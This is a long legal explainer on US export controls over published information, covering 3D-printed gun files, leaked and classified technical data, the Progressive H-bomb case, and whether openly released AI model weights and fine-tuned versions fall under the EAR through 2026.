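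Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* treats the Third Circuit's ruling as confirmation that states may restrict 3D-printed gun files. Everytown, a gun-control group, had filed a brief supporting New Jersey, and its title overstates the ruling, because the court found only that one complaint was defective. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), by contrast, reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code if judges find it expressive.

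In their petition to the Supreme Court, Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit should have followed *Junger* and considered the files' function only after accepting them as speech. The order matters because New Jersey must justify its law with evidence if the First Amendment covers the files. Otherwise, the state does not have to defend the law on free-speech grounds, and a publisher can lose before anyone examines the files.

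The two courts do disagree, though perhaps by less than the petition suggests. The teaching programs in *Junger* would probably pass the Third Circuit's test too. Even if the gun files are covered as speech, the challenge to New Jersey's law might fail. The Second Circuit accepted that the DVD program was speech but still upheld the ban, and New Jersey could argue that untraceable guns are a more serious harm than copied films.

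Other judges have begun to use the Third Circuit's test. According to Blackman and Flores, a federal court in Florida called the ruling persuasive two weeks later in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, another dispute about code and free speech. The court refused temporary relief because the complaint lacked the necessary facts.

The docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. In September the Court asked it to respond, which usually means at least one justice was interested. The state filed its opposition on November 25, and by early December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case. The Court could agree to decide only the petition's first question, which is whether the case belongs in Texas.

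### Did taking the files down limit access?

*Forbes* reported in May 2013 that people had downloaded the Liberator files more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department's letter arrived the same week, but other sites kept sharing copies. Blackman and Flores, who represent the company, write that "millions of downloads" followed its publications of 2012–2013 and 2018. Download counts are a poor measure of how many guns people printed, since many people who download a famous file never print it.

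American law also does not reach every designer. The FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun, came from a designer in Germany in 2020 and became much better known than the Liberator among people who print weapons. It avoids commercially made gun parts, which are hard to buy in much of Europe.

Everytown collected figures from 20 American cities and reported that police recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose from about 30 in 2020 to more than 300 in 2024. These are few compared with all the guns that police recover, and the increase does not show that the federal rule failed. Over the same period, printers became cheaper and better, and police became better at recognizing printed guns. In most states, Americans could lawfully get the files from one another anyway.

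No study seems to have compared access to a gun file before and after its removal, so the effect of removal is uncertain. It clearly failed to make the Liberator files unavailable. It may work better for a new design that few people have copied, or for casual users who would download a file from a well-known site but would not search for it elsewhere. A restriction before the first posting is more likely to work than an order to take down a famous file, but courts have traditionally found that kind of restriction the hardest to justify.

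## Does publication end export control for good?

"Publication ends export control" can mean that nobody can recall the copies, or that no license requirement can ever apply to the information again. The first is usually true of a file that many people want, but often false if only a few people saw the file before its owner took it down. The second is true only for now, because the agency that wrote the exclusion for published information can change it. The exclusion also covers only what the author published, and it does not apply to classified information.

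### Leaks and unauthorized posts

Whether information is published under the EAR depends on whether someone has made it available to the public, not on whether that person had the right to. Suppose an employee uploads a chipmaker's secret etching process to an open website. The employee may be sued or prosecuted for trade secret theft. But once anyone can download the process and pass it on, it appears to be published, and an engineer who finds it can email it to Seoul without a license. The chipmaker could argue that its trade secret rights are a "restriction" on dissemination. BIS has rejected that argument for copyright but does not seem to have addressed trade secrets.

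Taking a web page down an hour after posting it may not bring the technology on it back under the EAR, because the EAR's test is whether the technology "has been made available". The ITAR use the present tense, requiring that information "is published" and "is generally accessible or available". If a library withdrew the only public copy of a weapons manual, the manual's contents could arguably come back under ITAR control.

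In 2015, the State Department proposed a rule that would have kept technical data under export control after an unauthorized release and penalized people who knowingly passed it on. By telling someone that the release was unauthorized, the department could have made it illegal for that person to keep sharing a file that people who didn't know could still share.

That provision never took effect, and the appeals court in the Stagg case rejected the view behind it for material available in bookstores and libraries. Judge Leval added that the finding has preclusive effect, so the government could not reopen the point in a later case against the firm.

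Data that has leaked only onto the internet is less safe to share. Gibson Dunn (2008), a law firm, reported that DDTC had told an exporter that military photos downloaded from the internet are not automatically in the public domain. Leval did not decide which websites qualify. Someone who republishes such data may have less protection than the 2015 draft offered, because the ITAR's civil penalty provision does not state a knowledge requirement. Leval noted this but took no view on it. Criminal penalties, however, require a willful violation.

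The State Department does not appear to have penalized anyone merely for republishing data that someone else had released. Its 2013 letter about the Liberator pistol went to the original publisher, and copies stayed up on other sites. Judge Jones, dissenting from Davis's opinion, wrote that the department had never before, in nearly 40 years, sought enforcement against posting any kind of file on the internet.

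The department has nevertheless claimed the power. Its lawyers confirmed to the appeals court in 2016 that it read the existing rules as Stagg feared. They argued that republication can add to the danger, for instance by moving data from an obscure journal to the internet. This is a fair point about harm, but the department's reading is hard to reconcile with its earlier position. As Export Law Blog points out, the department said during the *Bernstein* encryption case that it was unreasonable to read the rules as requiring prior approval. Even a rule that the government asserts but never enforces deters careful people, as it deterred Stagg.

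A republisher would also have a constitutional defense. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a radio host for playing an illegally recorded telephone call, because the host had no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. The defense might be weaker for technical data such as the dimensions of a missile part, because a court could see less public value in publishing them.

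Public domain data does not need an ITAR license for export to China, as Clif Burns, who advised the defense of Chi Mak, explains in Export Law Blog's *Here We Go Again* (2008). One trade lawyer had concluded otherwise from the prosecution of Mak, an engineer convicted of trying to send naval technical data to China. The prosecutors agreed to a jury instruction that the ITAR do not cover public domain data. The defense said the documents had been presented at a naval engineers' conference, but the jury may have decided that the conference was not open to the public.

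### What stays controlled when the basic design is public

If a company publishes drawings of a turbine blade, publication removes export controls only from the information in the drawings, not from the casting schedule the company left out. A patent likewise removes controls only from what it discloses.

Improvements also start out unpublished. Under a note in the State Department's 2015 draft, modifying an existing design creates a new item with its own technical data. The draft lapsed, but Leval reached a similar result by distinguishing form from content. Public data stays public if someone changes the typeface or cuts superfluous text, but changing the technical content of data about a weapon produces new data, which needs a license. An engineer who reshapes a published missile fin to reduce drag therefore needs a license to show a foreign colleague the new drawing, but not the old one.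 (Modified versions of openly released AI models raise a similar question.) If the design is dual-use, the engineer can usually remove the restriction by publishing the improvement too.

Compiling published facts is a harder case. In 2013 the State Department wrote that people who combine public data to apply it to a weapon nearly always use company secrets too, or produce a new collection that is no longer public. Leval held that public facts do not lose their status because someone presents them together. But the court left open the government's narrower claim, that an expert who combines public data for use in a weapon may create controlled technical data. This claim has some merit, because an expert who picks out the only method that works from a dozen published ways to make a part conveys something that none of the sources does.

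Private advice can also need approval. Under the EAR, an engineer who answers a foreign company's questions by repeating a published article releases nothing controlled, but one who adds unpublished know-how releases controlled information. Under the ITAR, the help may be a defense service even if all the information is public. The State Department has been inconsistent on this point. In 2013 it said that using publicly available information would not be a defense service, but its 2015 draft would have covered training in the use of a weapon "regardless of whether technical data is used". Burns (2009) criticized a settlement in which the department asserted that even dual-use software can be used to provide a defense service. Burns asked whether teaching a foreign arms maker to use an ordinary design program would count, and found no clear answer.

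### Classified information and Restricted Data

Under the presidential order on classification, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information. The EAR's definition of "published" covers only unclassified information. The ITAR's definition of public domain has no such limit, but the laws on espionage and classified information apply regardless of the ITAR.

The government can have reason to withhold a secret that has already leaked, because several versions may be in circulation and official confirmation would show which one is right. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1985) describes a case about the number of attackers that American nuclear facilities must be able to repel. Several estimates were public, and one of them might have been correct. The court still let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold the real figure, because the estimates did not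 show which number the commission had chosen.

Nuclear weapons information has its own, stricter rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines *Restricted Data* as "all data concerning" three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it, regardless of who wrote it or whether it has been published. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, the government described such data as "classified at birth", meaning that even a private writer's original work could be secret from the moment of writing.

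The government made that argument in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. According to the district court's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979), the magazine's managing editor sent the Energy Department a copy in February and asked it to check the technical facts. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

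The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the information in public sources. Judge Robert Warren accepted that some of it was public, but found that no published source correctly described the type of design used in American hydrogen bombs. He thought the article would not enable someone to build a bomb at home, but could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" in developing one. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs at the time.

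In March 1979 Warren stopped publication of the disputed passages, an order he believed was the first of its kind in American history. His main reason was the "disparity of risk". A mistaken order against the magazine would infringe the freedom of the press, but a judge could correct it later, whereas mistakenly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

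The order could not stop other people from working out the same information, and the publicity encouraged them to try. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account, mentions nuclear "hobbyists" who were determined to prove that the information was not secret. One of them, a California programmer named Charles Hansen, set out similar information in a letter. The government obtained a restraining order against a student newspaper in Berkeley, but on September 16 another paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter in full.

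The Justice Department gave up the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. The magazine's editor said the case had cost it $150,000 so far. The Seventh Circuit never reviewed Warren's reasoning, and its entry for *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) contains little more than the word "dismissed". The Progressive ran Morland's article as its November cover story.

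The government dropped the case because the order had become useless. The law had not changed, though people often remember the case as a victory for the press. The Justice Department announced a preliminary inquiry into whether anyone had broken the court orders or the Atomic Energy Act. No prosecution seems to have followed, and the definition of Restricted Data still contains no exception for published information. Courts have not settled whether the government can constitutionally apply that definition to a private writer's own work.

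### When the agency changes the rule

Information that is lawfully public today could become controlled later, because the exclusion for published information is a regulation, which BIS can amend. The eCFR lists three amendments to section 734.7 since BIS rewrote it in June 2016. Two concern the paragraph that keeps some gun files controlled even when anyone can download them.

An agency can make such a change quickly. In 2015 the State Department said its export rules were exempt from the usual duty to consult the public, although it invited comments anyway. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS a similar exemption, so BIS could publish and enforce a new restriction on the same day.

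The gun-file paragraph shows that BIS can deny the exclusion to a whole class of public files. But the gun files moved directly from the State Department's control to BIS's, so they don't show what happens when BIS withdraws the exclusion from files that people have been sharing freely. The closest precedent is Defense Distributed's brief release of its files in July 2018, which a judge blocked without being able to retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

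A new restriction would also be harder to defend in court than an old one. The government would have to explain why Americans may not repeat what foreigners can already read. If it said the first posting was a mistake, a judge would probably ask what the ban could still achieve.

### Posted on day 1, banned on day 30

Suppose an engineer in Oregon designs an infrared sensor whose performance puts it on the Commerce Control List and, with the employer's consent, posts the complete design online on day 1. The design is now published, so nobody needs a license to share it. On day 30, BIS issues a rule under which designs for such sensors remain subject to the EAR even when they are online. By then, strangers have posted copies in Canada, Germany, India, Brazil and China.

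| Who | What the EAR require from day 30 | Can the United States enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Take the file down or get a license | Yes |
| An American web host | Stop sending the file abroad without a license | Yes, once BIS identifies the host |
| An American who downloaded it on day 10 | Get any necessary license before emailing it abroad or giving it to a foreign national | Only if someone notices |
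| The mirror operators in Canada, Germany and India | Get any necessary license before sending it to another country | Only with help from their governments |
| The mirror operators in Brazil and China | The same | Hardly at all |

The government cannot punish the engineer for having the file online during the first 29 days, because the Constitution forbids criminal punishment for an act that was lawful at the time. But if the file stays up, each later download from abroad is arguably a new export. The American who downloaded it on day 10 can keep it, use it and share it with other Americans.

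The EAR also apply to American technology abroad, so in principle the German operator must check whether a license is required before letting someone in Brazil download the file, though a German court is unlikely to enforce this requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security has described its definition of "published" as substantially the same as those of the four international export control groups to which the United States belongs. Canada, Germany and India belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that covers infrared sensors, so their own export rules probably do not restrict the file, and the American amendment does not change those rules.

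BIS could still pressure a mirror operator by adding it to the Entity List, which would cut off its access to most American technology, and prosecutors could charge an operator who later traveled to the United States. These measures might persuade a company with American customers, but probably not an anonymous volunteer. Copyright might work better in some countries if the engineer had not allowed copying.

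The government has more control over what the engineer never posted. If the engineer kept the calibration method private, emailing it or the unpublished design of an improved sensor to the Brazilian operator would need the same license on day 1 as on day 31. After day 30, the engineer could no longer avoid the license by posting that design online.

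## Are openly released AI model weights outside export control?

Openly released model weights are generally outside US export control. If anyone can download a model's weights and pass them on, the weights are published under the EAR, and nobody needs an export license to share them, however capable the model is. This is less certain when the developer chooses who may download the weights or forbids people to send them to certain countries. In January 2025, BIS added the weights of the most powerful models to its control list, but excluded published weights. BIS never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026.

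### What is a weights file?

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which usually start out random. During training, the model guesses the next word in an enormous number of texts, and a computer adjusts the numbers to improve the guesses. When training ends, the developer saves the numbers in a file. A separate, much smaller program uses them to do the arithmetic that turns a question into an answer. At two bytes per number, a model with 65 billion weights fills about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

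Microsoft (2026) describes open-weight models as those that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". A free chatbot is not open-weight if its users receive only answers and cannot download the model. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, but historically did not treat letting foreigners use software on an American server as one, provided they could not download it or receive any code. An open release therefore depends on the exclusion for published information, which a hosted service historically did not need.

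Weights do not fit neatly into the EAR's categories. The regulations define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions for a computer. Weights are not instructions in the ordinary sense, since they do nothing until a program reads them. They look more like technology, and BIS apparently agreed in 2025, when it listed weights under a technology number, 4E091.

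Whether model weights are classed as software, technology or neither makes no difference for an open release. The definition of "published" covers both software and technology, and under a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's current text, information outside the definition of technology is generally not subject to the EAR. The classification could matter to a developer that keeps its weights secret and wants to argue that they are neither software nor technology.

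### Posting a model that anyone can download

An American startup might upload a new language model to Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models, under a license that lets anyone copy and redistribute it. The weights are then published, because the EAR lists posting on internet sites "available to the public" as one way to publish, and its exceptions for encryption software and gun files do not apply to an ordinary language model. BIS's guidance on technology "made public by the transaction in question" should protect the upload itself.

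A company on the Entity List can then download the model, because that list restricts only items subject to the EAR. Foreign competitors can also build on it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories initially built their models on Llama, the open-weight model family from the American company Meta.

The definition has no exception for dangerous abilities, in biology or any other field. But if a defense contractor trained a model to guide a particular missile, the weights could fall under the ITAR's Munitions List, and posting them on an ordinary website would not clearly put them in the public domain.

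### What the licenses allow

Some developers use a standard open-source license and others write their own. Ripple-65B, an American model from November 2026, uses the standard Apache 2.0 license, according to the online guide *AI Open Weight Models*. The table compares it with five models from 2025.

| Model | Developer's country | License | Relevant limits | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple-65B | United States | Apache 2.0 | None | Yes |
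| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | United States | Apache 2.0 | None | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | MIT | None | Yes |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | China | Modified MIT | Very large commercial products must display the model's name | Yes |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | United States | Meta's own | Bans some uses; the largest companies need permission; withholds rights from people and companies based in the European Union | Very probably |
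| Hunyuan-A13B (Tencent) | China | Tencent's own | No use or distribution in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea | Unsettled |

The first four answers are about as settled as they can be without a ruling from BIS or a court. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licenses let recipients copy, change, sell and share the model for any purpose. Recipients must keep the copyright notices, but that does not stop anyone from getting the file. Moonshot's extra condition only affects how a company presents its product.

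Meta's license is more restrictive. Among other things, it forbids using Llama 4 for weapons or for work subject to the ITAR. It also requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for a license. But the EAR's test concerns restrictions on "further dissemination". Someone who promises not to build a weapon with a model can still give copies to other people, and Meta's license lets recipients redistribute the weights if they include the agreement.

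The clause about Europe is harder to defend because it withholds rights from a large part of the public, but it limits what Europeans may do with the model and does not obviously stop an American from posting a copy. BIS's conduct also helps Meta. When BIS left published models out of its 2025 entry, Llama 3.1 was the most prominent American open-weight model, and its license had similar bans on certain uses and the same threshold for large companies. The exemption would have made little sense if Llama had not qualified.

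Tencent's license is the hardest case because it forbids recipients to distribute the model outside a defined territory, which on its face restricts further dissemination. Tencent could reply that BIS does not count copyright as such a restriction, and that an owner who permits copying in only some countries is merely exercising its copyright.

That reply assumes that copyright covers weights, which is doubtful because American copyright requires a human author and a computer sets the numbers during training. Without copyright, Tencent's limit rests on contract alone, and BIS's answer about copyright does not cover contracts. A developer with no copyright in its weights would then have a weaker claim to have published them than a developer with copyright. A court might avoid this odd result by asking only whether the public can actually get the file, in which case Hunyuan would count as published.

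The answer currently makes little practical difference because no entry on the control list names model weights any more. An unpublished model in the United States is therefore probably EAR99, and its owner can send it to most recipients without a license. A Chinese model may also be outside the EAR because it is foreign. Outside the United States, the only foreign items the rules cover are certain ones made with American technology, so they may not cover a file that Tencent sends from Shenzhen to São Paulo. They would cover an unpublished copy on a laptop in Ohio.

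### Gates, selected testers and leaks

Some developers make people fill in a form before downloading. On Hugging Face, a developer can approve everyone who submits the form automatically or review each request by hand. If approval is automatic, having to accept terms and give a name should not prevent the weights from counting as published, any more than free registration does on other sites. A developer that blocks downloads only from embargoed countries probably keeps the exclusion for published information too. Otherwise, blocking those countries would make the weights harder to share with everyone else.

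Approving users individually is riskier, as it is for any site whose staff turn people away. The uncertainty may be brief if the license lets approved users redistribute the weights, because the weights are published once one of them posts an ungated copy. It lasts longer if the license forbids sharing them.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied, under a noncommercial license that did not let them pass the file on. The weights were not published at that point, so sending them to an approved researcher in another country was an export, though it did not necessarily require an export license.

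A developer planning a full release could argue that an earlier, limited one falls under the rule for drafts, which also covers material sent to researchers doing fundamental research. The rule includes "some other representation of knowledge", which is broad enough for weights. However, the developer must intend to make the information public "if accepted for publication or presentation". That condition fits a journal article better than a model whose developer will decide for itself whether to release it after seeing the test results. Testers who sign a non-disclosure agreement about their findings also may not be doing fundamental research. BIS does not seem to have addressed whether the rule covers limited releases of weights, so a company should check whether it needs a license before giving unreleased weights to foreign testers.

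University laboratories have a simpler option, the fundamental research exclusion. It can cover a model's weights even before they are online if the model results from research that the laboratory is free to publish and the laboratory intends to release the weights.

About a week after Meta began sharing LLaMA, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread. Meta had not authorized this, but the weights appear to have become published once the public could download and share them, like the chipmaker's leaked etching process. Leaking a small version of a model does not publish the larger one.

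### How the AI Diffusion Rule treated open models

BIS first put model weights on the control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. In the rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons and could support powerful cyberattacks. The rule restricted exports of advanced chips and the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

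ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The count included later training as well as the initial run. Exporting such weights to any country would have required a license. BIS would normally have approved applications for 17 allies and partners, such as Japan and Germany, and refused them for everywhere else.

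The entry did not cover published weights, regardless of how many operations were used to train them. BIS's legal reason was that the EAR do not apply to published technology and software. It also made a policy judgment in the preamble that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones.

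The entry covered a closed model only if training it took at least 10^26 operations and at least as many as the most advanced published model had taken. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the entry would not have covered a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26.

This was sensible, since a license requirement achieves little when foreigners can download something at least as good. But counting operations is a crude way to compare models, because a developer with better methods or data can train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Companies also often keep their totals secret, so a developer might not have known what *S* was. ArentFox Schiff note that developers could classify their own models using BIS guidance, use technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute or the Energy Department, or ask BIS for a classification. Another weakness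 was that a foreign laboratory could have loosened the American controls by publishing a very large model.

Under a different test, models derived from open ones stayed outside entry 4E091 unless the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. The two limits are equal if training that open model took 10^26 operations. If it took 4 × 10^26, a company could add up to 10^26 operations and keep the resulting model secret without it coming under the entry.

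Few companies would have come near these limits in early 2025. Meta had reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. A company that started from that model would have had to add another 6.2 × 10^25 operations to reach 10^26, more than Meta used for the original.

The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025, text in AGORA) extended the controls to some foreign-made weights, and a note kept them controlled after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or quantization (rounding the numbers to make the file smaller). The rule's security guidelines for approved data centers stated that they did not "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". Because the publication had to be intentional, a data center could not excuse a leak by saying that the weights were now public.

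BIS's policy reason has weakened since then. A 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI, cited in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), found that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI now puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The preamble's concern about amateurs making weapons also applies at least as strongly to a model that anyone can download. The legal reason has not changed, because it never depended on how capable open models were.

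### How 4E091 ended

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to Pillsbury. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule.

The announcement did not repeal 4E091, which stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Pillsbury describes companies as having to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule for review that was meant to rescind parts of the framework. BIS withdrew the rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

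The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formalized the repeal on November 19, 2026, in an interim final rule mainly about foreign companies' remote access to advanced chips. BIS wrote that it was rescinding the worldwide license requirement and "other regulatory changes" made by the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed 4E091. Some provisions on chips survive, including a license exception for manufacturing them. The repeal is in force, though BIS is accepting comments until January 2027.

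Removing the entry also removed its exemptions for published weights and for models derived from them. This did not tighten the rules for open models, because the exemptions applied only to that entry. Published weights are outside the EAR under section 734.7, as they were before 2025. The regulations no longer state this specifically for AI models, but developers can still cite the 2025 rule as evidence of how BIS understood its definition of "published".

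### Who controls a fine-tuned version?

*Beyond the Binary* reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models. Many are modified versions of someone else's model. Under the ordinary rule, a modified model's export control status depends on whether its own weights are public.

Suppose a chemical company downloads an open model and trains it further on its private records of how to make a corrosion-resistant valve. The original weights are still published, but the new ones are not, because nobody outside the company can get them. If the company posts the new weights, they become published too. Until then, they are subject to the EAR. If they can reproduce controlled know-how about the valve, the company should treat them like a document containing that know-how. Otherwise, they are probably EAR99.

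Many people fine-tune a model by training a small add-on file and leaving the original weights unchanged, so only the add-on's status is uncertain. A version quantized with a public method should count as published even before anyone posts it, though BIS has not said this about weights. The quantized file is a less precise copy of public numbers and contains no new information.

### What stays controlled around an open release

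Releasing the weights does not release the methods behind them. The startup from the earlier example may keep its training code and data-selection techniques private, and recipients usually cannot work these out from the weights. Most of this know-how is probably EAR99, so whether the startup needs a license to share it will usually depend on who receives it.

Suppose a Chinese company on the Entity List downloads the startup's model and emails the startup's engineers for help. The engineers can send the company a link to the public manual, because the manual is also published. But if they explain an unpublished way to make the model run faster, they are exporting technology subject to the EAR to a listed company and will generally need a license, even if the technology is EAR99.

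The startup also has to find out who owns its customers. In 2025, BIS issued a rule that would extend the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but then suspended it. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. A support contract with a listed company's subsidiary that is lawful without a license before that date could require one afterward.

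The EAR restricts helping foreign weapons programs and certain foreign military intelligence users. Such help can be unlawful without a license even if it involves only public information. An American engineer who installs an open model for a foreign military intelligence agency could violate these rules, even though the agency could have downloaded the model itself.

Treasury sanctions can prohibit Americans from providing services to a sanctioned person or country whether or not the item is subject to the EAR. Sanctions law exempts some existing "informational materials," but it is unclear whether this exemption covers model weights. Uploading weights publicly carries much less legal risk than sending them directly to a sanctioned company, and providing paid support to that company carries the most.

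The chips needed to run a large model also remain controlled. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". One of these is remote access to computing power. The November rule requires a license to export advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows the center will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A Chinese company can download an American model freely, but may have trouble renting enough computing power to train a much stronger successor.

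### What a developer can rely on in late 2026

A developer has the strongest case that its weights are outside export control if it posts all of them on a public site, under Apache 2.0, MIT or a similar license, without reviewing who downloads them. The text of the EAR's exclusion for published information directly covers such a release. A custom license that only bans harmful uses is nearly as safe. A developer that wants to restrict where copies go or approve each user should assume that the weights may still be subject to the EAR, and check recipients accordingly.

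A developer can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but under section 734.3(d), neither an opinion nor a classification from BIS counts as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. If a model has a specifically military purpose, the developer may therefore also need the State Department to decide whether the ITAR apply.

The present government has shown little interest in restricting open models. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI, which apparently leaves out open models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. But a voluntary framework does not legally protect developers if the policy changes. The Commerce Department can also act against a single company without warning, as it did in June 2026 when it told Anthropic that exporting two of its closed models required a license. Developers cannot count on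 the First Amendment either, since Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

A developer should therefore keep a dated copy of the download page and license, and a digital fingerprint of each file. If the rules change later, or someone disputes what was public, the developer can use these records to show which weights it released, when, and on what terms.

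## Could the government license the release of model weights?

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models, or to give any foreign person access to them. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick told the company that a license was "no longer required" in a June 30 letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

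The episode shows how quickly the government can act and which powers it is likely to use. It does not show that the government can stop an open release, because Anthropic had never posted the weights of either model. The government could probably require a license for some open releases, but it would first have to change a regulation or pass a law. The new rule would face a serious First Amendment challenge, and it would do little about weights that are already public or that come from abroad.

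### What the June letter could and could not reach

Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, a notice to a named company that a particular export now needs a license. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nobody had used one for an AI model before.

The letter cited two legal bases. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. 50 U.S.C. 4817, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence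 services. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that worry to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

Section 744.22(b) covers only items that are subject to the EAR, so BIS cannot use it to stop people from sharing weights that anyone can already download. Section 4817 is less clear, because the statute does not appear to exempt published information. But BIS's regulations do exclude it, and an agency generally has to follow its regulations until it amends them, which a private letter to one company does not do.

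Section 734.7, the rule for published information, probably did not help Anthropic, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that it gave the company a "plausible out". Customers sent questions to Anthropic's servers and got answers back, but nobody outside the company could download the weights. A customer who posts an answer online publishes only that answer, not the weights that produced it. For the rule to apply, Anthropic would have had to make the models freely available to everyone.

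The essay argues more persuasively that using a hosted model is not an export. BIS said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not release it, and three of its advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, treat remote use of software as outside the rules. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can ask a model enough questions to train an imitation on the answers, a technique called *distillation*. The essay answers that the EAR let Americans give object code to foreign nationals in the United States, even though a determined programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The letter had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights.

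If the essay is right, the current rules control only private transfers of weights, not hosted access or open release. This would be an odd distinction, but it follows from rules that BIS wrote before anyone sold access to such models.

No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued the government in Washington on June 23. Legion claimed that the directive exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the main sanctions statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. No judgment seems to have followed, and a court would probably consider the case moot.

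### Four routes to restricting an open release

| Route | Who can act | A first release by an American developer | Weights already posted | Weights made abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amend section 734.7 | BIS | Could need a license, if BIS also lists the weights | Americans could no longer send them abroad freely | Mostly out of reach, except for copies in the United States |
| New control-list entry alone | BIS | Stays free | No effect | No effect once public |
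| Is-informed letter before release | BIS | Perhaps needs a license | No effect | Rarely within reach |
| Statute | Congress | Could need a license, within constitutional limits | Congress could ban American hosting and use | The same |

BIS could add a paragraph to section 734.7 that keeps certain weights subject to the EAR even when they are online, as it did for gun files, and it could do so without consulting the public. It would also need to write a new control list entry, because with 4E091 gone the posted weights would otherwise be EAR99. The gun paragraph works because the list already had entries for guns.

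A licensing rule would also need a workable definition of the models it covers. An official can check whether a printer will accept a gun file, but no equally simple check exists for a dangerous model. Another threshold based on training operations would be crude, and a definition based on test results would require someone to run the tests before each release.

In practice, a license requirement of this kind would end open posting of the models it covered. As Just Security points out, developers would have to check who their users were, which would defeat the purpose of an open release. They could still distribute the weights to Americans through a site that screens visitors, as Defense Distributed does with its gun files.

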